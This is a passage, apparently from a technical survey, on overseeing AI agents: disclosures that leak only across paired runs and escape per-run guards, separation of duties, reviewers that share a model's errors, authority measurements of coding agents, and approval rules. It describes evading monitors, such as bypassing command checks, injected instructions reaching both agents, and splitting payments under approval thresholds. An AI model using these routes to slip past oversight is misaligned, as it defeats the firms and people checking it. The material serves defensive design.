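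People have to choose *D* and *α*, which can take considerable judgement. If *α* included the exact wording of a message, "I can do Thursday" and "Thursday works" would count as different disclosures. If *α* left out which slots the assistant offered, the rule would permit the leak.

### The proof

Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) gave rules like this one their name. An ordinary property classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable, while a hyperproperty classifies a whole system, represented by the set of all runs it can produce. For example, a requirement that the average response time across all runs be under a second is a hyperproperty, because a single slow run may be acceptable if enough others are fast. Hyperproperties whose violations can always be shown with *k* or fewer finite runs are called *k*-safety, and the calendar rule is 2-safety.

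The proof that a guard cannot detect such a violation from one run is short:

1. Take any run *t* by itself. The only run to compare it with is *t*.
2. A run discloses the same things as itself, so the set {*t*} obeys the rule.
3. Since every run obeys the rule when taken alone, an alarm about any single run is a false alarm.
4. A guard that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, including both runs of every pair that breaks the rule.

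The argument holds however the guard reaches its decision, so a more capable model or a longer record of the same run would not help. Kanchi already treats it as established that separate checks are inadequate.

The proof depends mostly on the definition, which limits what the result means in practice. Under the purpose rule, even a message that openly mentioned the interview would count as compliant when taken alone, but it would break the consent rule, and an ordinary guard could catch it. The theorem matters only for disclosures that look acceptable in themselves, and only when the assistant has some choice about what to disclose. If the office required the assistant always to offer the first free slot, the free-or-busy view would determine every answer. A guard could check that from one run, but it would also refuse many innocent offers.

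Another example from Clarkson and Schneider shows that it can also matter where one run ends and the next begins. A system splits a secret into *k* shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and must never release all *k* across all its runs. A guard that resets its count at the start of each session would let the shares out one at a time. Keeping the count across sessions solves this because it treats the runs as one long run. It wouldn't solve the calendar problem, where there is nothing to add up.

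Agents based on language models may also answer the same request differently by chance, so two different offers do not by themselves prove a leak. The appropriate rule is therefore statistical. Once the authorized information is fixed, the hidden reason should not change the probability of any offer. Pandey and colleagues prove that no single run can settle this for every possible agent, because a safe agent and a leaky one could both have produced it. Comparing many runs can give strong evidence but not certainty. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a guard for agents' tool calls, accordingly treats independence from secrets as a yardstick and does not claim to guarantee it.

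### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues then tested whether language models would notice the calendar leak. They wrote ten versions of the scenario and ran each three times, for 30 trials per model. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, first judged each step separately, then judged the two runs side by side.

| What the model saw | Trials, out of 30, in which it objected |
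|---|---|
| Single steps from the leaking runs | 0 for eight models, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Single steps from harmless runs | 0 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A single step that openly forwarded data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both leaking runs together | 30 for eight models, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

Kimi's three objections to the leaking runs probably reflect general caution, since it also objected to a harmless run. All the models caught the openly forwarded data every time, so they were clearly willing to object. When they missed the leak, it was because no single step contained evidence of it. Llama's 17 suggests that showing a model the evidence is not always enough.

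The published results do not include harmless pairs shown side by side, so they do not show how many false alarms a comparison would cause. A model that objected to every pair would also have scored 30. The experiment effectively covers ten artificial cases, because the three repetitions mainly tested whether the models were consistent.

Pandey and colleagues also built the scheduling assistant in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, and gave it a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose labels, data sources and consent. The guard allowed all three steps in both runs. A program that compared the runs flagged the difference but could not determine whether it came from a deliberate leak, an injected instruction or a harmless way of choosing between two free slots.

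### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6

The theorem shows that a guard would miss this kind of leak, but it doesn't show that agents leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues tested for such leaks by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 pairs of scheduling tasks with the same free and busy slots but different hidden reasons. They found no leak in 80 episodes, which puts the rate at no more than 3.7% with 95% confidence. Claude also refused an injected request to forward its output in all ten trials, and stayed within a narrow limit on sharing in another ten. With only ten trials each, the true failure rate on either test could be as high as 26%.

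The first analysis of the scheduling data indicated a leak, and the signal persisted when the researchers changed the random seeds. They then read the outputs and found that Claude had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that also appeared in a different phrase. In terms of the definition, the software had used the wrong *α*, and more careful statistics would not have revealed the error.

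The audit's results are reassuring, but they cover only one model on a few tasks. Pandey and colleagues stress that the safety came from the model's behaviour, which no guard verified, so a firm would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed models.

### How existing guards rate

Pandey and colleagues rated six published defences against eight classes of failure. Approval of each tool call covers none, because the approver in their scheme sees only the current action. CaMeL covers five and Fides covers seven, one of them only by raising some false alarms. None of the six covers the calendar leak. For Fides, this matches the designers' stated guarantee, which excludes secrets revealed by the agent's choice of what to do.

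The researchers based these ratings on the published designs and did not run the software. They gave each design the benefit of the doubt, so the real programs may do worse. To check which kinds of guard can detect which failures, they used abstract models small enough for a computer to list every possible run. This is good evidence that the classification is consistent, but not that the models resemble a working office with dozens of tools.

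### The options that remain

A firm can accept false alarms. The simplest way is to use a guard that blocks all meeting times once the assistant has read the reasons for the busy slots. This is safe but makes the assistant useless for scheduling. A less strict guard sends doubtful messages to a person for review, but the reviewer also sees only one run.

Another option is to audit the agent offline, as in the Claude study, by changing only the hidden reason and comparing many runs. This can reveal a tendency to leak before deployment, but it cannot stop a particular message afterwards.

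The guard could also compare runs while the agent is working. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) presents methods for checking formal rules of this kind on several runs, either in parallel or one after another. None of the six defences in the survey does this, but *MELON* (2025) compares runs to detect prompt injection. It repeats the agent's work with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the call was probably prompted by something the agent had read. To detect the calendar leak, the guard would instead have to keep the request the same and change the reason for the busy slot.

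*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a second run in a related setting, where an assistant might reveal one customer's data to another. Language models that only imagined a second run did no better than guessing. With a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, they averaged 90% accuracy. The rule must specify what to compare. Comparing only the requested piece of information missed almost every leak elsewhere in the answer, while comparing everything flagged roughly three quarters of harmless answers. Each check also requires the agent to do its work twice, and the second run must not send real emails or make real payments.

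The remaining option is to withhold the unauthorized context. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", an interview and an ordinary meeting look the same to the assistant, so its offers cannot depend on the difference. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes an older form of this idea, secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times at different security levels. Pandey and colleagues suggest the equivalent for agents, in which a separate run produces each disclosure from the authorized information alone. Where it is practical, this is the most attractive option because it prevents the leak without anyone having to detect it. However, it requires an extra run and loses whatever the hidden information would have contributed. For example, if the only obstacle on Thursday is a lunch the manager would happily move, an assistant that sees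 only "busy" will tell Harlow Print that Thursday is full.

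## Separation of duties between agents, reviewers and people

Withholding information can prevent leaks, but the office assistant has to read an invoice to pay it. For payments, firms have long relied on separation of duties, a rule that at least two distinct principals must act to produce a sensitive outcome. A mistake or fraud then succeeds only if none of them stops it.

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) brought this practice from bookkeeping into computer security. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about keeping their records correct than about secrecy, which was the main concern of military systems. In their model, people change important data only through certified programs, and the system records who may run which program on which data. Nobody who can certify a program is allowed to run it. Clark and Wilson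 accepted that two employees can conspire, and suggested choosing the participants at random so that a fraudster cannot count on being paired with an accomplice.

The assistant's bookkeeping role covers all three steps of a payment: adding the supplier, preparing the payment and releasing it. The office could split this role into supplier clerk, preparer and releaser, but would then have to decide how strictly to keep the three roles apart.

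### Static separation

Static separation limits which roles a principal may hold at all. A constraint consists of a set *C* of conflicting roles and a number *n*, which is at least 2. For every principal *u*, it requires:

|{ *r* ∈ *C* : (*u*, *r*) ∈ *UA* }| < *n*

*UA* is the user assignment from the core RBAC model, so the formula means that no principal may hold *n* or more of the roles in *C*. If *C* contains the three payment roles and *n* is 2, the firm needs three principals to pay a new supplier. If *n* is 3, a principal may hold any two of the roles, so two principals are enough.

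The looser setting, with *n* at 3, saves a salary but lets one bookkeeper both prepare and release payments. That bookkeeper could overpay a real supplier, for example by sending Harlow Print 48,000 euros instead of 4,800, although paying a fictitious one would take all three roles. The office can prevent one person from doing this by adding a second constraint that covers only the preparer and the releaser, with *n* at 2. Two people can still do all the work if one of them also adds suppliers.

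### Checking that the roles keep the steps apart

The firm constrains roles to ensure that no group of fewer than *k* principals holds all the permissions that a sensitive task requires. *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) distinguishes the constraint from this goal and analyzes when the constraint achieves it.

A constraint on a set of conflicting roles, *C*, can easily fail to separate duties. Suppose an administrator creates a holiday cover role that can both prepare and release payments, and forgets to add it to *C*. Whoever holds it has two conflicting permissions but only one role, which isn't in *C*, so no constraint is violated.

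Li and colleagues showed that software can check a constraint quickly by counting each principal's roles. Directly checking the aim, that no group smaller than the required number can complete the task, is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always find one or rule it out quickly in large systems. The obvious method is to test every group that is one principal too small. If a task should need six of 40 principals, that means testing 658,008 groups of five. Deciding whether a set of constraints guarantees the aim under every assignment it permits is also coNP-complete.

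A small office that wants to stop anyone from paying a supplier alone can check this rule easily. At least two principals must act together (*k* = 2), so the administrator only has to check each principal in turn. The check gets harder as *k* grows, and an agent that can create other agents makes the list of principals hard to keep up to date.

### Dynamic separation

Dynamic separation lets a principal hold conflicting roles but limits which ones it may use in the same session *s*:

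|roles(*s*) ∩ *C*| < *n*

The office already does this when the client lets the assistant use either the correspondence or the bookkeeping role, but not both. The same rule applied to payments, with *n* set to 2, would let the assistant prepare a payment in one session and release it in another.

Separating duties only by session barely hinders a dishonest bookkeeper, who can log out and log in again. It is more useful against prompt injection if the second session starts with an empty context. But the payment order carries over, and a stranger may have written its reference field. Both sessions also use the same model, which may misread the same invoice twice.

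### History-based separation

History-based separation depends on what each principal has already done to an item. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes it alongside several other variants. A principal may hold and use every permission for a task, but may not carry out all the steps on the same item. The office could adopt a stricter version, in which nobody may release a payment that they prepared or that goes to a supplier they added.

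The table compares the three forms when one bookkeeper attempts two steps. In each case *n* is 2.

| What the bookkeeper attempts | Static | Dynamic | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and release payment 17 in one session | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Prepare payment 17 on Tuesday and release it on Wednesday | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Prepare payment 17 on Tuesday and release a colleague's payment 18 on Wednesday | refuse | allow | allow |

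The history-based form probably suits a small office best, because two people can cover everything by checking each other's payments. It requires more of the guard, which must keep a reliable record of who did what to each item. The record must account for edits, because a releaser who corrects the amount before releasing a payment has in effect prepared a new one.

### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) applies the same idea to reading. It comes from financial firms, where an analyst who advises one bank must not see a rival bank's confidential files. The policy sorts companies into conflict classes, such as banks and oil companies. An analyst may open file *o* only if, for every file *o′* that she has already opened:

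company(*o*) = company(*o′*) or class(*o*) ≠ class(*o′*)

She can start with any bank, but once she has chosen one, she can't access the others. In the office, Harlow Print and a competing printer might both send confidential quotes. An assistant that has read Harlow Print's quote could still read the landlord's letters, but not the competitor's quote.

An analyst remembers what she has read, so her history still matters on her next job. An agent that restarts with an empty context and no memory files keeps nothing it read earlier. The guard should therefore record what could have reached the agent's current context, which may be less than everything the agent has ever opened.

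Brewer and Nash noticed that an analyst could copy a bank's secrets into an oil company's file, where an analyst working for a rival bank could read them. They therefore restricted writing as well as reading, and agents that share a notes folder need the same restriction.

### What makes two agents distinct

All these rules depend on counting principals, so they work only if the principals are really separate. An administrator can give a preparing agent and a releasing agent different passwords in a few minutes. This separates their entries in the log, but one party may still be making both decisions.

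If the agent that prepares a payment also writes the releasing agent's instructions, it can tell that agent to approve. If it can create agents and assign roles, it can create its own releasing agent. If the releasing agent receives the preparing agent's whole conversation, a single instruction hidden there reaches both. Even with separate contexts, both may read the same forged invoice and accept it as genuine. People can lose their independence in a similar way, because a manager who approves payments from the assistant's summary sees only what the assistant included.

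Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a scale for grading independence instead of just declaring it. They wrote it for audits of AI agents, but it applies equally well to payment reviewers.

| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What the reviewer shares with the agent | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
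| 1 | Another team under the same management | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organization that the firm pays | At most a cloud host | Signed logs that an outside witness can check |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component | Records from a protected environment that can prove which software ran |

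The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an attacker can choose the weakest point. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a purchasing agent that matches invoices to orders and deliveries. If an internal audit team checks it using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, the review gets grades of 1, 0 and 1. The overall grade is therefore 0, the same as if the agent had reviewed itself. A review by an outside firm that uses another vendor's model, a fixed program for matching invoices and well-protected records gets 2, 3 and 3, or 2 overall.

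These results come from analysis, not an experiment. Taking the lowest grade makes sense only if a 1 represents about the same protection in every column, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge they have to assume.

### How shared errors undo the gain

An example with illustrative figures shows the effect of sharing a model. Suppose 1,000 forged invoices arrive and the assistant proposes to pay 50 of them (5%). A reviewing model, tested separately on all 1,000, accepts 100 (10%) as genuine.

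| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals from the assistant | 5% | 5% |
| Share of those that the reviewer misses | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful payments that go through | 0.5% | 3% |

The reviewer has the same 10% error rate over the full set in both columns. In practice, though, it sees only the 50 bad invoices that the assistant missed, and if the two models have similar weaknesses, these are the ones it is most likely to miss too. In that case, a firm that relied on the separate test would expect five bad payments but get 30.

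The general formula uses the correlation *ρ* between the two models' errors. If the assistant misses a fault with probability *p*A and the reviewer with probability *p*B, then:

Pr(both miss) = *p*A *p*B + *ρ* √( *p*A(1 − *p*A) *p*B(1 − *p*B) )

With 5% and 10%, a correlation of zero gives 0.5%, and a correlation of about 0.38 is enough to give 3%.

Extra reviewers of the same kind help only up to a point. Suppose a fault fools every model in a family with probability *γ*, and that each of *k* reviewers otherwise misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that it gets past all of them is:

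*γ* + (1 − *γ*) *q*ᵏ

If *γ* is 3% and *q* is 7%, one reviewer misses 9.8% of faults and two miss 3.5%, but adding more reviewers can't reduce this below 3%. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate a worse case, in which 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses are shared with the agent and an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The audit then reveals only 5.9% of the detectable faults that the agent missed.

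### Measurements of shared errors

Several studies have measured how often models fail together, but few have studied an agent and its reviewer. The closest figures come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which of them six AI review systems caught. The correlation between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. At those correlations and the error rates in the example, between 1.8% and 4.0% of the forged invoices would get through. Correlations from astrophysics may not apply to invoices, however.

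Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which matters if a firm treats agreement between them as confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong, and more accurate models agreed more often. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Buying better models may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more similar.

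The effect was stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Each extra judge on a panel of AI models adds little independent information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. It also found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in a random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore helps, but its errors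 will still tend to overlap with those of the first.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a firm should use the same model or a different one for a second review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had several models review them. Two reviews by the original model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7%. The different model may have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original. Giving the original model a fresh context made no significant difference, although that comparison also changed the information the reviewer had about the task.

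The study is small and has one author, Song, but its results fit those of the other studies. A reviewer from another developer is worth having if it is also capable. That can't be assumed, since *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that none of ten models could tell wrong code from correct code well enough to serve as the check.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compare these figures with a measure of shared failures from safety engineering. Engineers expect 0.5% to 5% of failures in diverse programmable equipment to have a common cause. Applying the same measure to the nine judges' results gives as much as 46%. The comparison is rough because the judges were rating text, not auditing anything.

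A check that doesn't use a language model avoids much of the problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself. In the office, the purchase order serves as the specification. A short program can compare the invoice with the order and the bank details on file, and nothing written in the invoice can make it ignore a difference. The program will still miss problems its author didn't anticipate.

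Even unrelated reviewers tend to struggle with the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Similarly, a very good forgery may deceive both the assistant and the person who reviews its payments, even though they don't share a model.

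### AuthorityLens: the smallest groups that can act

A firm with several agents and reviewers needs to know which of them can act alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this. It lists outcomes worth controlling, such as deleting a file outside the project, and looks for each outcome's minimal coalitions. A minimal coalition is a group of principals that can bring about the outcome, but only if every member takes part.

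The office might have any of these arrangements for paying a supplier.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can pay alone | {assistant} | 1 |
| A second assistant has the same grants | {assistant}, {second assistant} | 1 |
| The manager must release each payment | {assistant, manager} | 2 |

Only the arrangement in the third row separates authority. The second row has more agents but no more control, because either assistant can pay without the other. Chen and colleagues call this replication of authority.

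Let *X* be the full list of outcomes and *X*c the outcomes that some coalition can bring about under a given configuration. Let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*, and *d*(*p*, *x*) the size of the smallest one that includes principal *p*. The three measures are:

- System Authority = |*X*c| / |*X*|, the share of outcomes that are possible at all.
- Authority Separation = (1 / |*X*c|) Σ *m*(*x*), summed over *X*c, the average number of principals that a possible outcome needs.
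- Principal Authority of *p* = (1 / |*X*|) Σ 1 / *d*(*p*, *x*), summed over *X*. A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one partner, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition for that outcome.

### Codex in Ask mode

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode) in 13 configurations. They listed 599 outcomes, including reading private files, changing access rights and deploying software. To find the coalitions, they inspected the source code of specific versions and ran tests on synthetic data, with each approval decision supplied in advance.

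In Codex's Ask mode, the user must approve some actions. Of 599 outcomes, the assistant could bring about 318 alone and 279 only together with the user. The other two were impossible.

- System Authority = 597 / 599 = 0.997
- Authority Separation = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467
- Principal Authority of the assistant = (318 + 279 / 2) / 599 = 0.764
- Principal Authority of the user = (279 / 2) / 599 = 0.233

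So even in a mode whose full name is "Ask for approval", the assistant could bring about 53% of the outcomes without asking anyone.

### What the other configurations allow

The next table shows how many of the 599 outcomes needed one, two or three principals.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Impossible | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
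| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with model reviewer | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model reviewer | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |

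Codex's "Full Access" mode adds only two outcomes to those Codex could already reach, but it also lets Codex reach 279 others without the approval they previously required from someone else.

OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor. The agent keeps its shell and can hand work to other agents, so it can still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, all of them alone. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduces the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

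Checks on individual commands had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues found ways around some of them in Codex and OpenCode. In Codex, a sandbox still protected files outside the project, so the agent needed approval to delete them. OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell, so the agent could delete such files without approval.

Gemini's optional model reviewer does not change which outcomes are possible, but it adds one required principal to nearly all of them. The exceptions are 11 outcomes that finish before anything reaches the reviewer.

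Agents that created other agents mostly gave them the same authority they had themselves. In Codex, each new assistant had the same score as the original, 0.764 in Ask mode, and the original kept its score however many it created. OpenCode's helper for exploring code scored 0.896 and could do everything the main agent could, so a firm can't judge a created agent's power from its job title. Gemini limits one of its helpers to reading files, and that helper scored only 0.115.

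### What the count leaves out

Authority Separation counts principals, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as separate, however diligent or independent it is. In Codex's Auto mode, a model called Guardian takes over the user's approvals, but the score is 1.467, the same as in Ask mode. Gemini's Yolo mode with the model reviewer scores higher than either, at 1.993, although a person takes part in only seven outcomes. These scores would stay the same if the reviewer ran on the agent's own model and shared all of its weaknesses.

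A reviewer may also be able to act alone. Guardian could bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself, most of which involved reading files. Tools may help a reviewer investigate, but they also make it another agent that someone has to watch.

The measures also treat all outcomes as equally important. A configuration could have a good average because it requires two principals for hundreds of minor actions, even if it lets the assistant release payments alone. An office would do better to look at the coalitions for the few outcomes that matter most to it. The researchers may also have missed some routes, in which case the true number of required principals would be lower than they report.

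### L3M: separation built into the software

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of the same name from researchers at Amazon. A harness is the program around a model that carries out its tool calls. L3M's design rule for separation of duties is that nobody who can author an action should also authorize it, and no process that can read private data should also send data out. The researchers wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

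L3M enforces some of these separations for every agent:

- An agent can issue grants to agents it creates, but never to itself. A new agent's grant can't exceed its creator's.
- An agent may edit a build file, which lists the commands for turning source code into a program, but only a person can approve one for use. The approval applies to the exact bytes that the person reviewed, so any later edit cancels it.
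- Once a step in a container build (a build in an isolated environment) has had access to private source code, no later step in that plan can use the network.

L3M still lets agents write small tools for themselves and run them without a person's approval, because such a tool can use only the permissions that the agent that wrote it already has. The agent in a sense authorizes its own program, but it gains no new authority.

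Other separations are optional. A user could give one agent the private files and no network, and another the network and no private files, and let them communicate only by message. Let *S* be the private data, *M* everything the private agent writes to the researcher, *E* everything the researcher sends out, and *Z* the public information. If *M* always has a fixed length of *k* bytes and the two agents have no other connection, then:

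*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits

*I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, so the researcher cannot reveal more than the message contained, however many web pages it visits. The limit may still allow a large leak, since a 100-byte message holds 800 bits, enough for 61 salaries at 13 bits each. L3M does not yet enforce this limit, and it doesn't stop a user from giving the same agent both the private files and the network. The timing of messages could also carry information.

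### What L3M proves and what it assumes

The proofs cover particular checks in the code that L3M runs.

| What the proof establishes | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|
| No agent grants to itself, and a new agent's grant lies within its creator's | A person may later grant more |
| A program that an agent writes names only approved building blocks | The compiler and the code behind those blocks work correctly |
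| By default, every call that can't be undone and has no preset limit goes to review | The review may reach the wrong verdict |
| No step in a container plan regains the network after a step with private source | The container software follows the plan |

Eisenach and colleagues argue that these checks together confine an agent, but they have not proved this for the whole system. They assume that an attacker may take full control of the model's behavior. The proofs show limits on what such a model can reach, but it can still do harm using the permissions it was granted.

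The weakest separation in L3M is probably between the agent and its reviewer. The reviewer is a model with no tools, so it avoids the problem of Guardian's extra powers. By default it is a smaller model than the agent's, but if the user has not configured one, L3M uses the agent's own model. That would score 0 or 1 for shared components on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Eisenach and colleagues describe review as an additional defence and rely on the permissions to set the boundary.

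Eisenach and colleagues measured how these restrictions affected performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do technical work on a computer. Claude Opus 5 solved 41.7% of the tasks in up to three attempts when it had a shell and no review. Without the shell, using only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance, it solved 27.0%, a difference of only about five tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5% with the same model and all permission checks off, although L3M had not yet been tuned for performance.

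Having Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the agent's shell calls made no significant difference to the success rate, but it required about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens. The reviewer and the agent's model, which come from the same developer, still disagreed at the end of 2.4% of the reviews, which is when L3M would normally ask a person. The experiment did not measure how many harmful calls the reviewer would have caught.

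## When approval is required and what it covers

An assistant that needed the manager's approval for every tool call would save the office little work, so most systems ask about only some calls, as L3M does with those it cannot undo. Conditional approval is a grant that takes effect for a given call only after a stated condition holds, usually a decision by a person or a reviewing model. A complete rule has four parts:

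- Trigger: the assistant must ask before it releases a payment of more than 1,000 euros.
- Decider: the manager answers.
- Scope: the answer covers this amount, to this bank account, for this invoice.
- Duration: it works once and lapses after an hour.

The approver can be a person, a model or a fixed program, as long as the agent cannot supply the answer. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, count an approval as protection only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat often fails this test. They cite a case in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and the stranger who had requested the reset gave both answers. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, lets the model request a human decision, but only a function that the application supplies can return one.

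The manager may also be away when the agent asks for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent a reference number for the pending request, so it can work on other tasks while it waits.

### Deny, ask and allow rules

Guards usually apply three kinds of rule. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule holds it for a decision, and an allow rule lets it through. One call can match several rules, so the order of checking matters. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

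In simplified notation, the office might have these rules:

```
deny    release_payment  when bank details changed in past 30 days
ask     release_payment  when amount > 1000
allow   release_payment  when supplier is on the list
```

Suppose the assistant tries to release 4,800 euros to Harlow Print, which is on the list. If the firm changed its bank details last week, the guard refuses without asking the manager. Otherwise the payment matches the ask rule, and the guard holds it until the manager decides. A payment of 300 euros matches only the allow rule and goes through without approval.

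Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for another agent system, gives a different order: deny, then allow, then ask. With the same three rules, the 4,800 euro payment would then go through without approval, because Harlow Print is on the list. To keep the approval step, the administrator would have to limit the allow rule to payments of up to 1,000 euros. Anyone who copied the rules from one product to the other could remove an approval step without noticing.

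Longer sequences leave more room for this mistake. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a call passes through the developer's own hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules and finally a function that the developer writes to decide. An earlier step can approve a call before it reaches that function, but a developer might expect the function to review every call. The TypeScript version of the kit prints a warning when it detects a configuration that allows this.

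Approval rules that name a tool can miss other ways to get the same effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must ask before it emails an outsider. The agent adds the outsider to a meeting instead, and the calendar sends the invitation. The paper proposes requiring approval for the capability of sending anything outside, whichever tool provides it. Someone then has to identify every tool with that capability.

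### Choosing the trigger

A model can decide when to ask for approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that prompts a model to require approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful, and whenever the model is unsure. This handles unforeseen situations, but the model can misjudge them. Fixed triggers are more predictable, and usually depend on whether someone can undo the effect, how large it is, who receives it, what the agent has already read, or how much it has already spent.

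Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a careful definition of reversibility. An agent can exactly restore an earlier state only if three conditions hold:

- A full record of that state exists.
- The agent can write it back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Sending an email fails the last condition even if the assistant can delete the message. Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five classes. R0 calls only read, and R1 calls meet all three conditions. R2 calls leave a limited difference that the person in charge accepts. R3 is the default for destructive changes inside a closed system, and R4 covers disclosures to outsiders and calls that the software does not recognize. Calls in R2 and above require approval.

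A backup does not always make a change reversible. If the assistant damages the supplier list and a colleague then adds a firm, restoring the old copy erases the colleague's work. The classes also depend on judgement. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings, most of which an AI system had proposed, only 75 matched the draft registry.

Even a reversible action can do harm. The firm might recover a mistaken payment of 48,000 euros but be unable to pay wages in the meantime, which is a reason to add a trigger based on size. A trigger based on the recipient catches small payments to strangers. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, includes an optional review of an agent's first payment. The office should apply such a rule to new bank accounts as well as new names, because a fraudster may pose as a supplier the firm has paid for years.

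An ordinary call can become suspicious because of what the agent has already read. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared the guard with simpler triggers by replaying 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks. In 29 of those runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action.

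| Trigger | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | 9 | 1,087 |
| Any write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility class and session history | 29 | 1,904 |

If a firm already asks about every write, taking the session into account adds very little work. However, the guard held the 11 extra attack actions only because it treated a web visit as a way for data to leave. Without that assumption, it held only 18. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, and they don't show what would have happened after a refusal, when an agent might have tried another route.

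### When one payment becomes five

A fixed threshold checks each payment separately. If the assistant must ask before paying more than 1,000 euros, it can pay Harlow Print's 4,800 euros in five instalments of 960 and never ask. This can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. It buys three items at $90 each. No purchase needs approval, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

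The guard therefore needs a running total, as it did for the calendar disclosures. If the limit is 2,500 euros in any 30 days, the guard holds the third instalment, which would bring the total to 2,880. By then 1,920 euros have gone out, so the rule only limits the loss.

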